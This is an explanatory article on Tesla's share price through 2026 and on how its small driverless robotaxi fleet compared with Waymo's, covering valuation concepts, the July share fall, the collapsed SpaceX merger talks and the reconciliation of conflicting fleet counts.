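# Tesla's stock price and its robotaxi fleet in 2026

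## What are robotaxis, and what does a share price measure?

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. Passengers order and pay for a ride through a phone app, much as they would with Uber, but only inside a service area, the mapped part of a city where the operator offers rides. Two American companies matter most here. Tesla, led by Elon Musk, makes electric cars and batteries. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, develops self-driving systems and runs a taxi service with them. In 2026 investors valued Tesla at more than a trillion dollars, largely because they expected driverless taxis to become a huge business for it. But in July it had only a few dozen cars carrying passengers with no employee aboard, far fewer than Waymo. Whether the price was sensible depends on what those cars could do and what a share price measures.

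Tesla still gets most of its revenue from cars, which brought in $20.5 billion of its $28.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). But when Tesla's managers describe the company in its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report to US regulators, they put artificial intelligence first. By this they mean the driving software Full Self-Driving (FSD), a taxi service called Robotaxi, and Optimus, a humanoid robot still in development. Waymo has a narrower business. It fits its sensors and software to other manufacturers' vehicles, such as the Hyundai Ioniq 5, rather than building its own (Waymo, 2026). It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and became a separate subsidiary in 2016, according to *Seeing Like a Sedan* by the transport writer Andrew Miller.

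### Driver assistance, safety monitors and driverless cars

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its *Levels of Automation*. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the vehicle. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a limited service area, and nobody on board needs to be able to drive. At Level 5, it does so on every road and in all conditions.

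FSD (Supervised), the software Tesla sells to car owners, fits the Level 2 description. It can drive a car almost anywhere, including through junctions and on and off highways, but Tesla warns on its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page that the driver must supervise it and that it does not make the car autonomous. However good the software gets, it is a driver-assistance system as long as the person in the driving seat has to be ready to take over.

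A robotaxi with a safety monitor falls between that and Level 4. The software drives paying passengers, but an employee rides along to intervene if it errs. *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years* (Levin, 2026) described monitors in the front passenger seat in Austin, Texas, and drivers behind the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla says the Bay Area cars run on FSD (Supervised), which makes them closer to ordinary taxis with very capable driver-assistance software.

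A driverless robotaxi has no company employee in it. Tesla calls this "unsupervised" and Waymo calls it "rider-only". People may still be watching over a remote link or from a car behind.

A robotaxi with a monitor on board saves no labour, because the monitor costs about as much as a driver. It also provides weaker evidence about the software than a car without one, because when a monitor steps in before a crash, it is unclear what the car would have done alone.

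### Two ways to make a car see

Tesla relies on cameras, and its current cars have eight on the outside. The video goes into a neural network, software that learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. The network turns images directly into driving commands. Cameras do not measure distance, so the software has to estimate it by comparing the views from different cameras or from successive moments. At a company event in 2019, which Miller describes, Musk and his then head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, and that road builders design signs and signals for eyes, so a car with enough cameras and computing power should manage too. Musk called lidar, the laser sensor that rivals use, "a fool's errand", and argued that a car dependent on detailed maps would fail whenever the street changed. Cameras are also cheap, so Tesla can put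 them in every car it sells and collect training data from all of them, as Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes the company's work in Austin as "not location-specific" and says it would let Tesla enter other cities quickly at little extra cost. The known weaknesses are glare, darkness and fog, and the difficulty of finding out why a single large network made a particular mistake.

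Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps and three kinds of sensor. Before Waymo starts in a new area, it maps the streets down to kerbs, lane markers and stop signs, and the car works out its exact position by matching the map to what its sensors pick up. Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses and times their return, which gives a three-dimensional picture by day or night. Radar uses radio waves to measure the distance and speed of objects and, according to Waymo, works in rain, fog and snow. Cameras detect what the other two cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light. Waymo combines the three because they fail in different circumstances, so one can cover for another. The sixth-generation system that Waymo (2024) presented has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units, with a view of up to 500 metres. Waymo relies heavily on neural networks too, but according to Miller it keeps the network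 that perceives the road separate from the one that plans the route, so that engineers can tell which of them went wrong. Waymo's approach requires more hardware per car and a mapping job before every launch.

By Miller's figures, a Waymo car may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers in 2019, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car. If cameras are enough, Tesla could build cheap robotaxis in its existing factories and run them in any city, and much of the optimism about its shares is based on that assumption. The cost argument has since weakened because lidar prices have collapsed. Miller cites industry projections that a full set of sensors, including several lidars, might add only $2,000 to $3,000 to the cost of a car by 2030. The argument also assumes that the same software will drive safely anywhere without a team mapping the area first,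 which only driverless operation can test.

### The start in Austin

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, for a flat fee of $4.20 a ride. The cars were Model Y SUVs, the same model Tesla sells to the public. In *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*, Bernard Condon (2025) reported that 10 or 12 cars operated in a limited area, with an employee in the passenger seat and staff monitoring remotely. The cars were not driverless in the sense above, though the driver's seat was empty and some news reports called these the first paid Tesla rides without a human driver.

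The first driverless passenger rides came seven months later, on 22 January 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that day that "a few" cars without monitors would mix with the rest of the fleet and that their proportion would rise, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. The following week, Musk told investors on a call transcribed by VectorShift that these were paid rides and that Tesla had picked them more or less at random. The Drive (2026) used a passenger's video to show that Tesla employees were following at least some of the cars in chase cars. Driverless service still began in January 2026, but it would be expensive to expand with employees following the cars.

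Tesla intends to rely on the Model Y only temporarily. It has designed a two-seat robotaxi, the Cybercab, and began producing it in the second quarter of 2026. The Cybercab has no pedals or steering wheel, according to Suvrat Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, so it is useful as a taxi only if its software can drive without human help.

### What a share price measures

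A share is a small part of a company, and its owner has a claim on the same fraction of the profits, whether the company pays them out or reinvests them to earn more later. The share price is what buyers will pay today for a claim on this year's profit and every later year's.

Investors value distant profits less than near ones because they could invest money they have today elsewhere in the meantime, and because a profit expected in ten years may never arrive. They allow for both by discounting, which means dividing a future sum by one plus a yearly rate of return, once for each year of waiting. Suppose a company is likely to earn $100 in ten years and investors want 10% a year for taking the risk. The $100 is then worth 100 ÷ 1.1¹⁰ today, or about $39, the amount that would grow to $100 in ten years at 10% a year.

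Small changes in the assumptions can change the present value a lot. If the $100 comes two years late, it is worth about $32 today. If it comes on time but investors think the venture is riskier and want a 15% annual return, it is worth about $25. The $100 is also an average over possible outcomes, so it could represent an even chance of $200 or nothing. If most of a company's profits are expected far in the future, news about their timing or likelihood can therefore move its share price sharply, even when its current earnings stay the same.

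Tesla's shares rose 10% on the first trading day after the Austin launch, adding nearly $100 billion to the company's value, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Tesla shares soar after first robotaxi rides hit the road in Austin*. The fleet had only about ten cars, so the gain reflected buyers' higher estimate of what might follow from them, rather than the value of the cars themselves. A share price reflects what the people trading that day believe about future profits, and they can be wrong.

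### The terms that analysts use

**Market value** is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. Tesla had 3.75 billion shares outstanding on 23 January 2026, and the price had closed at $449.36 the day before, which gives about $1.69 trillion. But Tesla used an average of 3.23 billion shares to calculate its basic profit per share for the first quarter of 2026, and at that count the same price gives $1.45 trillion. Market values for the same day can therefore differ by more than $200 billion depending on the share count.

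**The forward earnings multiple** is the share price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. In June 2025 it was nearly 149 for Tesla, 31.6 for Microsoft and 9.3 for Ford, according to figures published by KSL. Tesla's buyers were therefore paying nearly $149 for each dollar of expected profit. A multiple can be high because profits are temporarily low, and Tesla's profits were under pressure, but that explains only part of the figure. Tesla earned about $3.8 billion over the four quarters to June 2026. If it earned that amount every year forever, those profits would be worth $38 billion today at a discount rate of 10%, or $76 billion at 5%, so nearly all of a trillion-dollar valuation has to come from growth.

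**A price target** is the share price that an analyst expects, usually about a year ahead. It can be below the current price even when the analyst thinks well of the business. In January 2026, Morgan Stanley forecast that Tesla could have millions of robotaxis by 2040 but kept its target at $425, about 5% below that day's close, as Asianet Newsable reported. The bank liked Tesla's prospects but thought the share price already reflected them. Some firms instead publish a fair value estimate, which is their view of what a share is worth now. Morningstar's *Tesla Earnings* raised its estimate that month after Tesla announced plans to expand its taxi service to more cities.

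**The addressable market** is the yearly sales open to all companies in a line of business. For taxis and ride-hailing worldwide, Miller gives about $243 billion in 2023 and a projection of $640 billion by 2032. These are fares, not profits, and no company collects all of them. If one firm won a quarter of the larger figure and kept 20 cents of every dollar as profit (both numbers are invented), it would earn $32 billion a year, and an investor would still have to discount that profit because it is years away. The market could also be bigger than projected, because cheaper rides would attract people who now drive themselves. Tasha Keeney of the investment firm ARK thinks fares could fall from about $2 a mile to as little as $0.25. In remarks collected by Asianet Newsable, she also puts the value of robotaxi platforms at more than $30 trillion by 2030. That figure estimates what all companies'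 robotaxi businesses would be worth, not their yearly sales.

**Sum-of-the-parts valuation** is a way to value a company with several unlike businesses. The analyst estimates the future profits of each business, discounts them at a rate that suits its risks, adds up the results along with any spare cash, and divides by the number of shares. For Tesla the parts are typically cars, energy storage, FSD subscriptions, Robotaxi and Optimus. Cars and energy storage have a record of sales and costs, but Robotaxi has very little. Tesla reports results for only two segments, automotive and energy, so outsiders cannot look up what the taxi service earns or loses. Because of this, some analysts instead subtract the parts they can value from the market price and treat the remainder as the price of the robotaxi business. But that remainder also includes the value of Optimus and any error in valuing the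 cars.

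## Was Tesla's stock at a record high in July 2026?

Tesla's stock was not at a record high in July 2026. Its highest closing price was $489.88, on 16 December 2025. The shares fell steeply in July and closed at $298.32 on the 29th, their lowest in a year and 39% below the record. Both prices come from Dow Jones market data, compiled on 23 November 2026, in Morningstar's *Tesla Up Nearly 13%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026). The data still listed the December close as the all-time high, so no close in July was higher.

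| Date | Closing price | Below the record |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | $489.88 | – |
| 31 December 2025 | about $450 | 8% |
| 22 July 2026 | about $374 | 24% |
| 23 July 2026 | about $320 | 35% |
| 29 July 2026 | $298.32 | 39% |
| 27 October 2026 | $407 | 17% |
| 12 November 2026 | $397.45 | 19% |
| 20 November 2026 | $345.82 | 29% |
| 23 November 2026 | about $385 | 21% |
| 27 November 2026 | $400 | 18% |
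| 30 November 2026 | $413.73 | 16% |
| 4 December 2026 | about $411 | 16% |

"About" marks rounded prices and prices that follow from published percentage changes.

### The record of December 2025

The record was related to robotaxis. Musk had just confirmed that Tesla was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside, not even a safety monitor, which suggested that driverless rides were close. Some later reports give a higher figure for that month. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Stock Down, Tesla EV Market Share Up* (2026), for example, gives a peak of $498, which must be an intraday price because the shares never closed that high.

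Driverless passenger rides began five weeks later, on 22 January 2026, but the shares closed that day 8% below the record. By July they had been trading around the high $300s for a while, and by early December they had still not returned to the record. Investors seem to have priced in the driverless service before it existed, and its small start gave them little reason to pay more.

### What happened in July

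On 2 July Tesla reported that it had delivered 480,126 cars in the second quarter, 25% more than a year earlier and a record for a second quarter. *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit* (Veiga, 2026) reports that this beat analysts' forecasts, but the shares fell about 7%. Shares that fall on good news often do so because traders hoped for even better news, or bought beforehand and then sold to take their profit. That explanation is only a guess in this case. The fall had no visible connection with robotaxis.

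The shares then rose on the news that Tesla had opened its Robotaxi service in Miami, its first city in Florida. Reuters reported in The Standard (2026) that the service covered only outlying parts of the city. The income from those few neighbourhoods can hardly have mattered to a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but the launch gave investors a sign that Tesla could keep opening in new places. On 23 July the shares lost whatever they had gained from the launch.

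Tesla had published its second-quarter results the evening before. Revenue was $28.24 billion, up 26% from a year earlier and well above the $26.42 billion that analysts had forecast. But profit, leaving out certain items, was 33 cents a share, down from 40 cents a year earlier and below the 53 cents that analysts had expected. Veiga attributes the decline to research and development spending, which rose about 49% to $2.37 billion. Analysts at the investment bank Oppenheimer pointed instead to lower profit margins on cars and batteries, which they blamed on tariffs and pricing.

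Tesla also spent more on factories, machinery and computers than in any earlier quarter. S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026) puts this capital spending at $5.79 billion, up 142% from a year earlier. That was $1.09 billion more than the cash the business brought in. Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's finance chief, expected capital spending of more than $25 billion in 2026, which left more than $16 billion for the second half, and further increases for two or three years after that. He was also arranging for Tesla to be able to borrow up to $30 billion. The spending itself can't have been much of a shock, because analysts had expected $6.4 billion, but they had also expected more profit.

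On the call with analysts that evening, Musk was more cautious about robotaxis than he had been a year before, when he said the service would be available to half the US population by the end of 2025. He now stressed the need to avoid accidents, and Tesla's managers gave no numbers or dates for adding robotaxis.

The timing of the fall doesn't show how much of it came from the robotaxis and how much from the financial results. The shares dropped about 4% in after-hours trading, the thinner trading that follows the market's official close. They were still down about 4% before the market opened the next morning, after traders had had all night to digest both the results and the call. The fall deepened in regular trading on 23 July, and the shares closed at about $320, roughly 14% down on the day and their lowest since the previous August. S&P Global connected the fall with weak earnings and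 low cash, while CleanTechnica stressed the doubts about Robotaxi. These explanations overlap, since Tesla was spending much of the money on robotaxis, computers for AI and the Optimus robot. Investors learned on the same evening that the costs of these projects were rising and that Musk didn't want to rush the robotaxis.

A shortfall of 20 cents in one quarter's profit per share is small compared with a fall of more than $50 in the share price. The fall makes more sense if buyers changed their expectations for later years. For example, at a discount rate of 10%, delaying all of a company's profits by a little over a year and a half lowers their present value by 14%. The price alone doesn't show whether buyers expected a delay, lower profits or greater risk.

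The shares fell another 7% over the next four trading days, to the low of 29 July. Tesla had lost about a fifth of its market value in one week.

Even so, the shares were expensive relative to Tesla's profits. Just before the fall, they traded at more than 166 times forward earnings, according to The Standard, up from nearly 149 times in June 2025. At about $374 a share, that implies analysts expected a profit of roughly $2.25 a share over the following year. On the same forecast, the multiple was still about 132 at the July low, and it would have been higher if analysts cut their forecasts after the disappointing results. So the argument that Tesla's share price was far ahead of its business holds even at the year's lowest price.

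### Recovery, and the merger that never happened

The shares recovered in August, fell 3.57% in September and stood at $407 on 27 October, 36% above the July low. Tesla's robotaxi fleet also grew over these months, but much of the autumn's share-price news was about a possible merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which also owns his AI business xAI.

SpaceX went public on 12 June. On the July results call, an analyst asked Musk about combining it with Tesla, and he said there was "more and more overlap", especially because of Terafab, a chip-making venture the two companies are building in Texas. In October he called a merger a good idea and said each company had set up a special committee of directors to examine one. He said he took no part in the discussions because he was the biggest shareholder in both companies. Tesla's shares were up 4% on 21 October after he backed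 the idea (Moadel, 2026, *Tesla Rises 4% Ahead of Q3 Report as Musk Backs SpaceX Merger*). They gained another 4% on 27 October while investors were still weighing the merger (Phillips, 2026, *Tesla Closed Up 4% at $407*).

A possible merger can raise a share price without any change in the business. In an all-stock merger, which the companies were reportedly discussing, shareholders swap their shares for shares in the combined company at an agreed ratio. Traders who expect the ratio to value Tesla above its market price buy Tesla shares beforehand, which pushes up the price. This increase is called a merger premium, and it disappears if the deal falls through.

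In mid-November a sell-off in AI shares interrupted the rise. Tesla fell 13% between its closes on 12 and 20 November. US shares overall had one of their worst weeks since the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Associated Press report in JC Post's *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly 23% that week, during a scandal over its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

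On 23 November, Nvidia's board gave Huang his job back. Nvidia's shares rose 31%, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, rose 6.5%. Tesla closed up 11.46%, according to Xinhua's report in Global Times, *US stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). This was one of Tesla's biggest daily gains of the year. The often-quoted gain of nearly 13% was measured at 10:17 that morning. Xinhua attributed Tesla's rise to the rally in chip shares, which Huang's return had set off, and mentioned no news about Tesla's taxis.

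Merger news dominated again within days. Bloomberg had already reported that the talks were advancing and that an announcement could come in December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla-SpaceX Merger Talks Advance, December Announcement Possible* (2026). On 27 November the shares rose more than 5% to exactly $400, which The News International's *Tesla stock hits major milestone amid SpaceX merger talks* (2026) attributed to reports of advanced talks. On 30 November the Wall Street Journal reported that a deal was close, and Tesla gained another 3.43%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). SpaceX rose 3.24%, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Shares Rise on Report of Possible Year-End Agreement* (2026), although the companies had announced no terms.

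The research firm New Constructs was less keen, calling the deal "the only way to bail out Tesla shareholders". *SpaceX Deal Is "The Only Way To Bail Out Tesla Shareholders"* (Tiarsmith, 2026) also reports that Tesla's chair warned that there was no agreement yet and that Tesla could not guarantee one.

On 7 December Tesla announced that the talks were over. The two committees had failed to agree on terms, including valuation, according to the company filing quoted in KSL's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger talks after failing to agree*. Before the market opened, Tesla's shares were down more than 9% and SpaceX's were up more than 2%, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Tesla, SpaceX call off merger talks after valuation deadlock* (2026). Later that day Tesla was down 11.89%, according to a Reuters figure cited in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *«تسلا» تهبط 12% بعد انهيار محادثات الاندماج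 مع «سبيس إكس»* (2026). That figure was recorded during trading and may differ from the close. Tesla's market value had been about $1.62 trillion the Friday before, so a fall of that size removed more than $190 billion.

Nic Puckrin, an analyst and founder of the financial information company Coin Bureau, told Reuters that the fall reflected how much the possible deal had added to Tesla's valuation. That probably explains most of the fall. Technology shares were also weak that day, with Nvidia down 6.9%, but the Nasdaq lost only 1.17%. Nothing new about the robotaxis had caused the fall, though Puckrin expected investors to go back to judging Tesla on its own businesses, including the risk that it fails to deliver on robotaxis and humanoid robots.

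This matters for analysts who estimate the value of Robotaxi by subtracting the value of Tesla's other businesses from its market value. At the end of November, the remainder would also have included some hope of a generous offer from SpaceX. July is a better month for this estimate, though investors were already asking about a merger then.

### Where the claim of a July record may have come from

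Any explanation of the mistake is conjecture. The simplest is that someone paired the record stock price of December 2025 with the few dozen driverless cars of July 2026. Both figures are correct, so a reader who didn't check the dates would have no reason to doubt the comparison.

July also brought other records that were easy to confuse with a record share price. Tesla's deliveries were its highest for any second quarter, and its investment spending was its highest for any quarter. A few weeks earlier, Musk had become the first person worth more than $1 trillion, but he passed that mark when SpaceX went public, so it did not indicate a record price for Tesla. On 30 November, the German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *WDH/AKTIEN IM FOKUS* (2026) that Tesla was at its highest since July, which could be misread to mean that July had been the peak.

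A more technical possibility is that someone mixed up Tesla's two share counts. At December's record price, the smaller count, 3.23 billion, gives a market value of $1.58 trillion. With the larger count, 3.75 billion, a price of only $422 gives the same value. Tesla's shares traded above $413 at some point in July, so someone who used the smaller count for December and the larger one for July could have calculated a July market value close to December's, or even above it. With the same count for both dates, December's value is well above July's.

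## How many robotaxis did Tesla have in July 2026, and how did that compare with Waymo?

In late July 2026 Tesla had roughly 30 driverless cars carrying passengers, and Waymo had about 3,000. Tesla gave investors no figure for its fleet, and outsiders' counts published that summer ranged from 14 to 175. Most were sound, but they measured different things. The high counts come from a vehicle list that Tesla files with the state of Texas, and the low ones from people who watch for the cars on the road.

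### Vehicles registered in Texas

Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to have a state permit to carry passengers or goods commercially in a vehicle with no human driver. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles page *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, a company applies online for free and declares, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic law, can bring themselves to a safe state if the software fails, and have insurance. The vehicles must be capable of at least Level 4 automation, but companies only have to declare this ability and nobody tests it independently, according to the news aggregator Particle News. An approved company maintains its own list of vehicles, adding and deleting them itself.

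These lists provided the first official public count of Tesla's Texas fleet. Tesla had 42 vehicles and Waymo had 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Avride, a much less famous robotaxi developer, had 317, according to EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026).

Bloomberg described the 42 cars as "operating as robotaxis", but registration doesn't prove that they were. *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, points out that the records don't show where a car runs or whether it has started carrying passengers. A company can list cars months before it needs them because listing is free and the permit doesn't expire. The Texas list also leaves out every car in Florida and California.

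Reports conflict on which Tesla models made up the 42. EVXL wrote that Tesla had certified only its Cybercabs as Level 4, but Electrek reported in *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* that it had certified its Model Ys. Electrek is more likely to be right, because Tesla's Model Ys were already carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, and from 28 May that was illegal without a permit.

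The Texas count is therefore best read as the maximum number of cars that Tesla could use for driverless rides in the state. Its growth shows how fast Tesla was preparing.

### Cars seen on the road

Robotaxi Tracker is a community project that estimates fleets from sightings, public records and company reports. It counts a car as active if somebody saw it on the road in the previous seven days, and it counts driverless cars separately from those with an employee aboard.

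CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) reports 39 driverless Teslas on 13 May, 27 of them in Austin. It also reports 48 cars in Austin that took riders, with or without a monitor, plus 56 inactive cars and 38 Cybercabs that Tesla was testing. One could therefore count 27, 48 or 142 Tesla robotaxis in Austin that day, depending on which cars one included.

The project misses any car that nobody reports. That is probably a bigger problem in outer Houston, or in a Florida city in its first week of service, than in Austin, where people had been following the cars for almost a year. The count also varies a lot because there are so few cars. It fell from 39 driverless cars in mid-May to 20 in the week to 26 May, and to 14 by mid-June. Tesla may have withdrawn cars, but some of the drop could be because fewer people were looking.

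Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026) reports that in May Austin officials put Tesla's fleet in the city at about 50 vehicles, close to Robotaxi Tracker's 48. This one outside check supports the tracker's count, unless the officials took their number from the tracker. Robotaxi Tracker is the better guide to how many driverless cars a passenger could have hailed, though its count is more likely to be too low than too high.

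### How 30, 84 and 175 fit together

The figure of roughly 30 comes from Benzinga's *Tesla Could 'Eventually Drop a Bomb on Waymo,' Gene Munster Says* (2026), a financial news report of 23 July. The investment bank JPMorgan put the number of vehicles in Texas at 84 in a June note. Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, gave the same number in its blog post *84 Driverless Teslas Now Operating in Texas* (2026). Bank of America's figure of 175, also for Texas, appeared in Benzinga's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Land Grab* (2026) on 17 July.

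| Date in 2026 | Teslas | What the number covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 39 | Driverless cars, all cities | CleanTechnica |
| Week to 26 May | 20 | Driverless cars, all cities | EVXL |
| 28 May | 42 | Registered vehicles, Texas | Bloomberg |
| Mid-June | 14 | Driverless cars, all cities | Electrek |
| June | 84 | Vehicles in Texas, almost certainly registrations | Basenor |
| 17 July | 175 | Vehicles in Texas, almost certainly registrations | Benzinga |
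| 23 July | roughly 30 | Driverless cars, including Austin, Dallas and Houston | Benzinga |

Benzinga's count of 30 cars covered Houston and Dallas as well as Austin. Austin had 27 of the 39 driverless cars in mid-May and 14 of the 20 later that month, or about 70% both times. At the same share, about 21 of the 30 cars would have been in Austin.

In late May, Electrek reported 20 driverless Teslas across all locations, but about a week later it gave that total as the number in Austin alone. Robotaxi Tracker's mid-June count of 31 active Teslas is also easy to mistake for a driverless count, but more than half of those cars had an employee aboard.

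Benzinga wrote that the driverless fleet had shrunk to 30 cars but named no source for the number. That was fewer than in mid-May but about twice the mid-June count. The number may leave out some cars in Florida, where Tesla had just started, but it can't be far off. On the results call of 22 July, the Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked why the fleet was still "in the dozens as opposed to hundreds". Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied that even a few vehicles can cover a lot of miles, The Standard reported.

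The figures of 84 and 175 are consistent with the growth in Texas registrations. According to Basenor, Tesla started with 42 registered cars on 28 May and passed 100 by 2 July. Bank of America reported an increase of more than 100 in the month to mid-July. Basenor described the 84 cars as driverless Teslas "now operating", which was a mistake if the figure came from the register.

Cybercabs probably account for much of the gap between 175 and 30. By 30 June there were more Cybercabs in Texas than driverless Model Ys, according to Basenor. But Juurikas (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* that in July only Tesla employees could ride in them, and only on the factory campus. According to IT之家, the Cybercab joined the public service in September. If half of the 175 were Cybercabs (an assumption, since their share could have changed by mid-July), nearly 90 of the cars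 had no paying passengers. The others that weren't in driverless service would have been Model Ys with monitors or cars waiting for the service to expand, and observers may have missed a few. Tesla was also stockpiling Model Ys with a rear camera washer, according to Juurikas, suggesting that it meant to use them as taxis.

### Cars with an employee aboard

Robotaxi Tracker counted 31 active Teslas in mid-June. Five in the San Francisco Bay Area had a driver behind the wheel, and 12 in Texas had a safety monitor. Only the other 14 were driverless, which is what investors were hoping for.

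In California, Tesla had a charter-party permit, the kind limousine companies use, but lacked the approvals for driverless rides. Its supervised cars there made up 107 of its 165 active ride-hailing cars in April, but only 9 were left by late May, according to Electrek.

This makes the total misleading as a measure of progress. Between April and mid-June it fell by 134 cars. Of those, 102 were Californian cars with drivers, and the rest came from the Texas fleet, which shrank from 58 to 26. Neither fall is strong evidence about whether the software was getting better at driving unsupervised, because a company moving from monitored to driverless cars might well retire some of the monitored ones first.

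Tesla said in July that paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in its robotaxis, 380,000 of them without an employee monitoring from inside the car. An employee was therefore aboard for about 85% of the distance. Comparing Tesla's total with Waymo's means comparing mostly supervised driving with driving that had no human at the wheel.

### Waymo's cars, cities and rides

The table compares Tesla and Waymo on each measure, using published figures from dates as close together as possible. The two estimates for Tesla are explained below.

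| Measure | Tesla | Waymo | Useful for judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in Austin, early May | about 50, some with monitors | more than 250 | Supply in one city |
| Registered vehicles in Texas, 28 May | 42 | 577 | Cars ready or nearly ready for use |
| Registered vehicles in Texas, June | 84 | 640 | Cars ready or nearly ready for use |
| Driverless cars in service, June to July | roughly 30 | about 3,000 | Progress in replacing drivers |
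| Metropolitan areas with driverless rides, July | 6 | 11 or 12 | Skill at opening in new places |
| Paid driverless rides a week | about 5,000 (estimate) | more than 500,000 | Size of the business |
| Driverless miles a week | about 38,000 (estimate) | 3.9 million | Scale of operations |
| Driverless miles in total | 380,000 | 271.3 million | Amount of evidence about safety |

Depending on the measure, Waymo leads Tesla by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 700, so a writer can choose one that makes Tesla look close behind or hopelessly far behind.

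Tesla gained on Waymo fastest when measured by registrations. Waymo had nearly 14 times as many registered vehicles in Texas as Tesla on 28 May, and fewer than 8 times as many in June. If Waymo still had about 640 in mid-July, it had fewer than 4 times as many as Tesla, which had 175. But Tesla had fewer driverless cars carrying passengers in July than in mid-May, so registrations alone would have misled shareholders about how quickly it was catching up.

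Registration doesn't prove that a Waymo car was in service either. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Waymo's Texas cars were split among Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Particle News wrote in the spring that Waymo had paused service in some Texas cities because of how its cars handled flooded roads.

Electrek put Waymo's nationwide fleet at about 3,000 cars in June, and Particle News put it at about 4,000. The lower number is safer to use, and it is still 100 times Tesla's driverless fleet.

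The gap between Tesla and Waymo was much smaller in number of cities, but that measure ignores how many cars each company ran in each city. By 22 July, Tesla offered driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Electrek listed 11 markets for Waymo, while the trade publication Smart Cities Dive counted 11 cities plus the San Francisco Bay Area. In late May, Tesla had three driverless cars in Dallas and three in Houston. Waymo, which opened in both cities in February, had carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas by 4 August and more than 100,000 in Houston by 20 August, although until then it took only people from its waiting list.

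Service areas can mislead in the same way. In early June, Tesla extended its driverless rides from a small part of South Austin to what it called "the entire Austin Metro area", according to Electrek, but the number of cars hardly changed. TechDefused's *Elon Musk promised robotaxis for half the US by year end* puts the area at 245 square miles and the number of driverless cars there at roughly 20. If that is right, Tesla had about one car for every 12 square miles. Waymo covered more than 1,400 square miles across all its markets, with about two cars per square mile. The Standard reported that Tesla also kept out of the centres of Houston, Orlando and Tampa, as it did in Miami.

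Rides are the best measure of the business, because each one brings in a fare. Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week earlier in 2026 and more than 500,000 by June, and it aimed for a million by the end of the year. Tesla measured its progress in miles, so its rides have to be estimated from its mileage.

### Miles without a driver

Waymo averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week from April to June, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla's driverless cars covered 380,000 miles in total, across six cities, between their first passenger rides on 22 January and the results call on 22 July. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would cover Tesla's total in about 16 hours. Waymo's Austin cars alone, which averaged 406,000 miles a week, would take just under seven days.

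Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so the latest total available in July was 220 million miles through March, from Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Reporters who compared Tesla's 380,000 miles with this number were comparing Tesla's total in July with Waymo's in March. Waymo has since reported 271.3 million miles through June, about 700 times Tesla's total.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles to the end of June 2026 |
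|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million |
| Austin | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million |

Waymo's total covers only these five areas and leaves out Dallas, Houston and several other cities where its cars were carrying passengers, so the weekly average is probably a little low. In an earlier safety update, Waymo said its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week.

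Waymo's running total goes back to 2020, before Tesla's service started, so weekly miles are a fairer comparison for July, but Tesla's have to be estimated. Its 380,000 miles over 26 weeks average fewer than 15,000 a week, which is too low for July because Elluswamy said weekly mileage was growing at a double-digit rate. If it had grown by exactly 10% every week since January, Tesla would have driven about 38,000 miles in the last of those weeks.

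Comparing fleet sizes gives a similar estimate. Waymo's 3,000 cars averaged about 1,300 miles each per week, and at that rate Tesla's 30 cars would have driven 39,000 miles. Both calculations are rough, and the spring dip in the number of cars makes perfectly steady growth unlikely, but both put Tesla at about 1% of Waymo's weekly driving. Waymo drove nearly 8 miles for every paid trip, and at that ratio 38,000 miles would have been about 5,000 Tesla rides.

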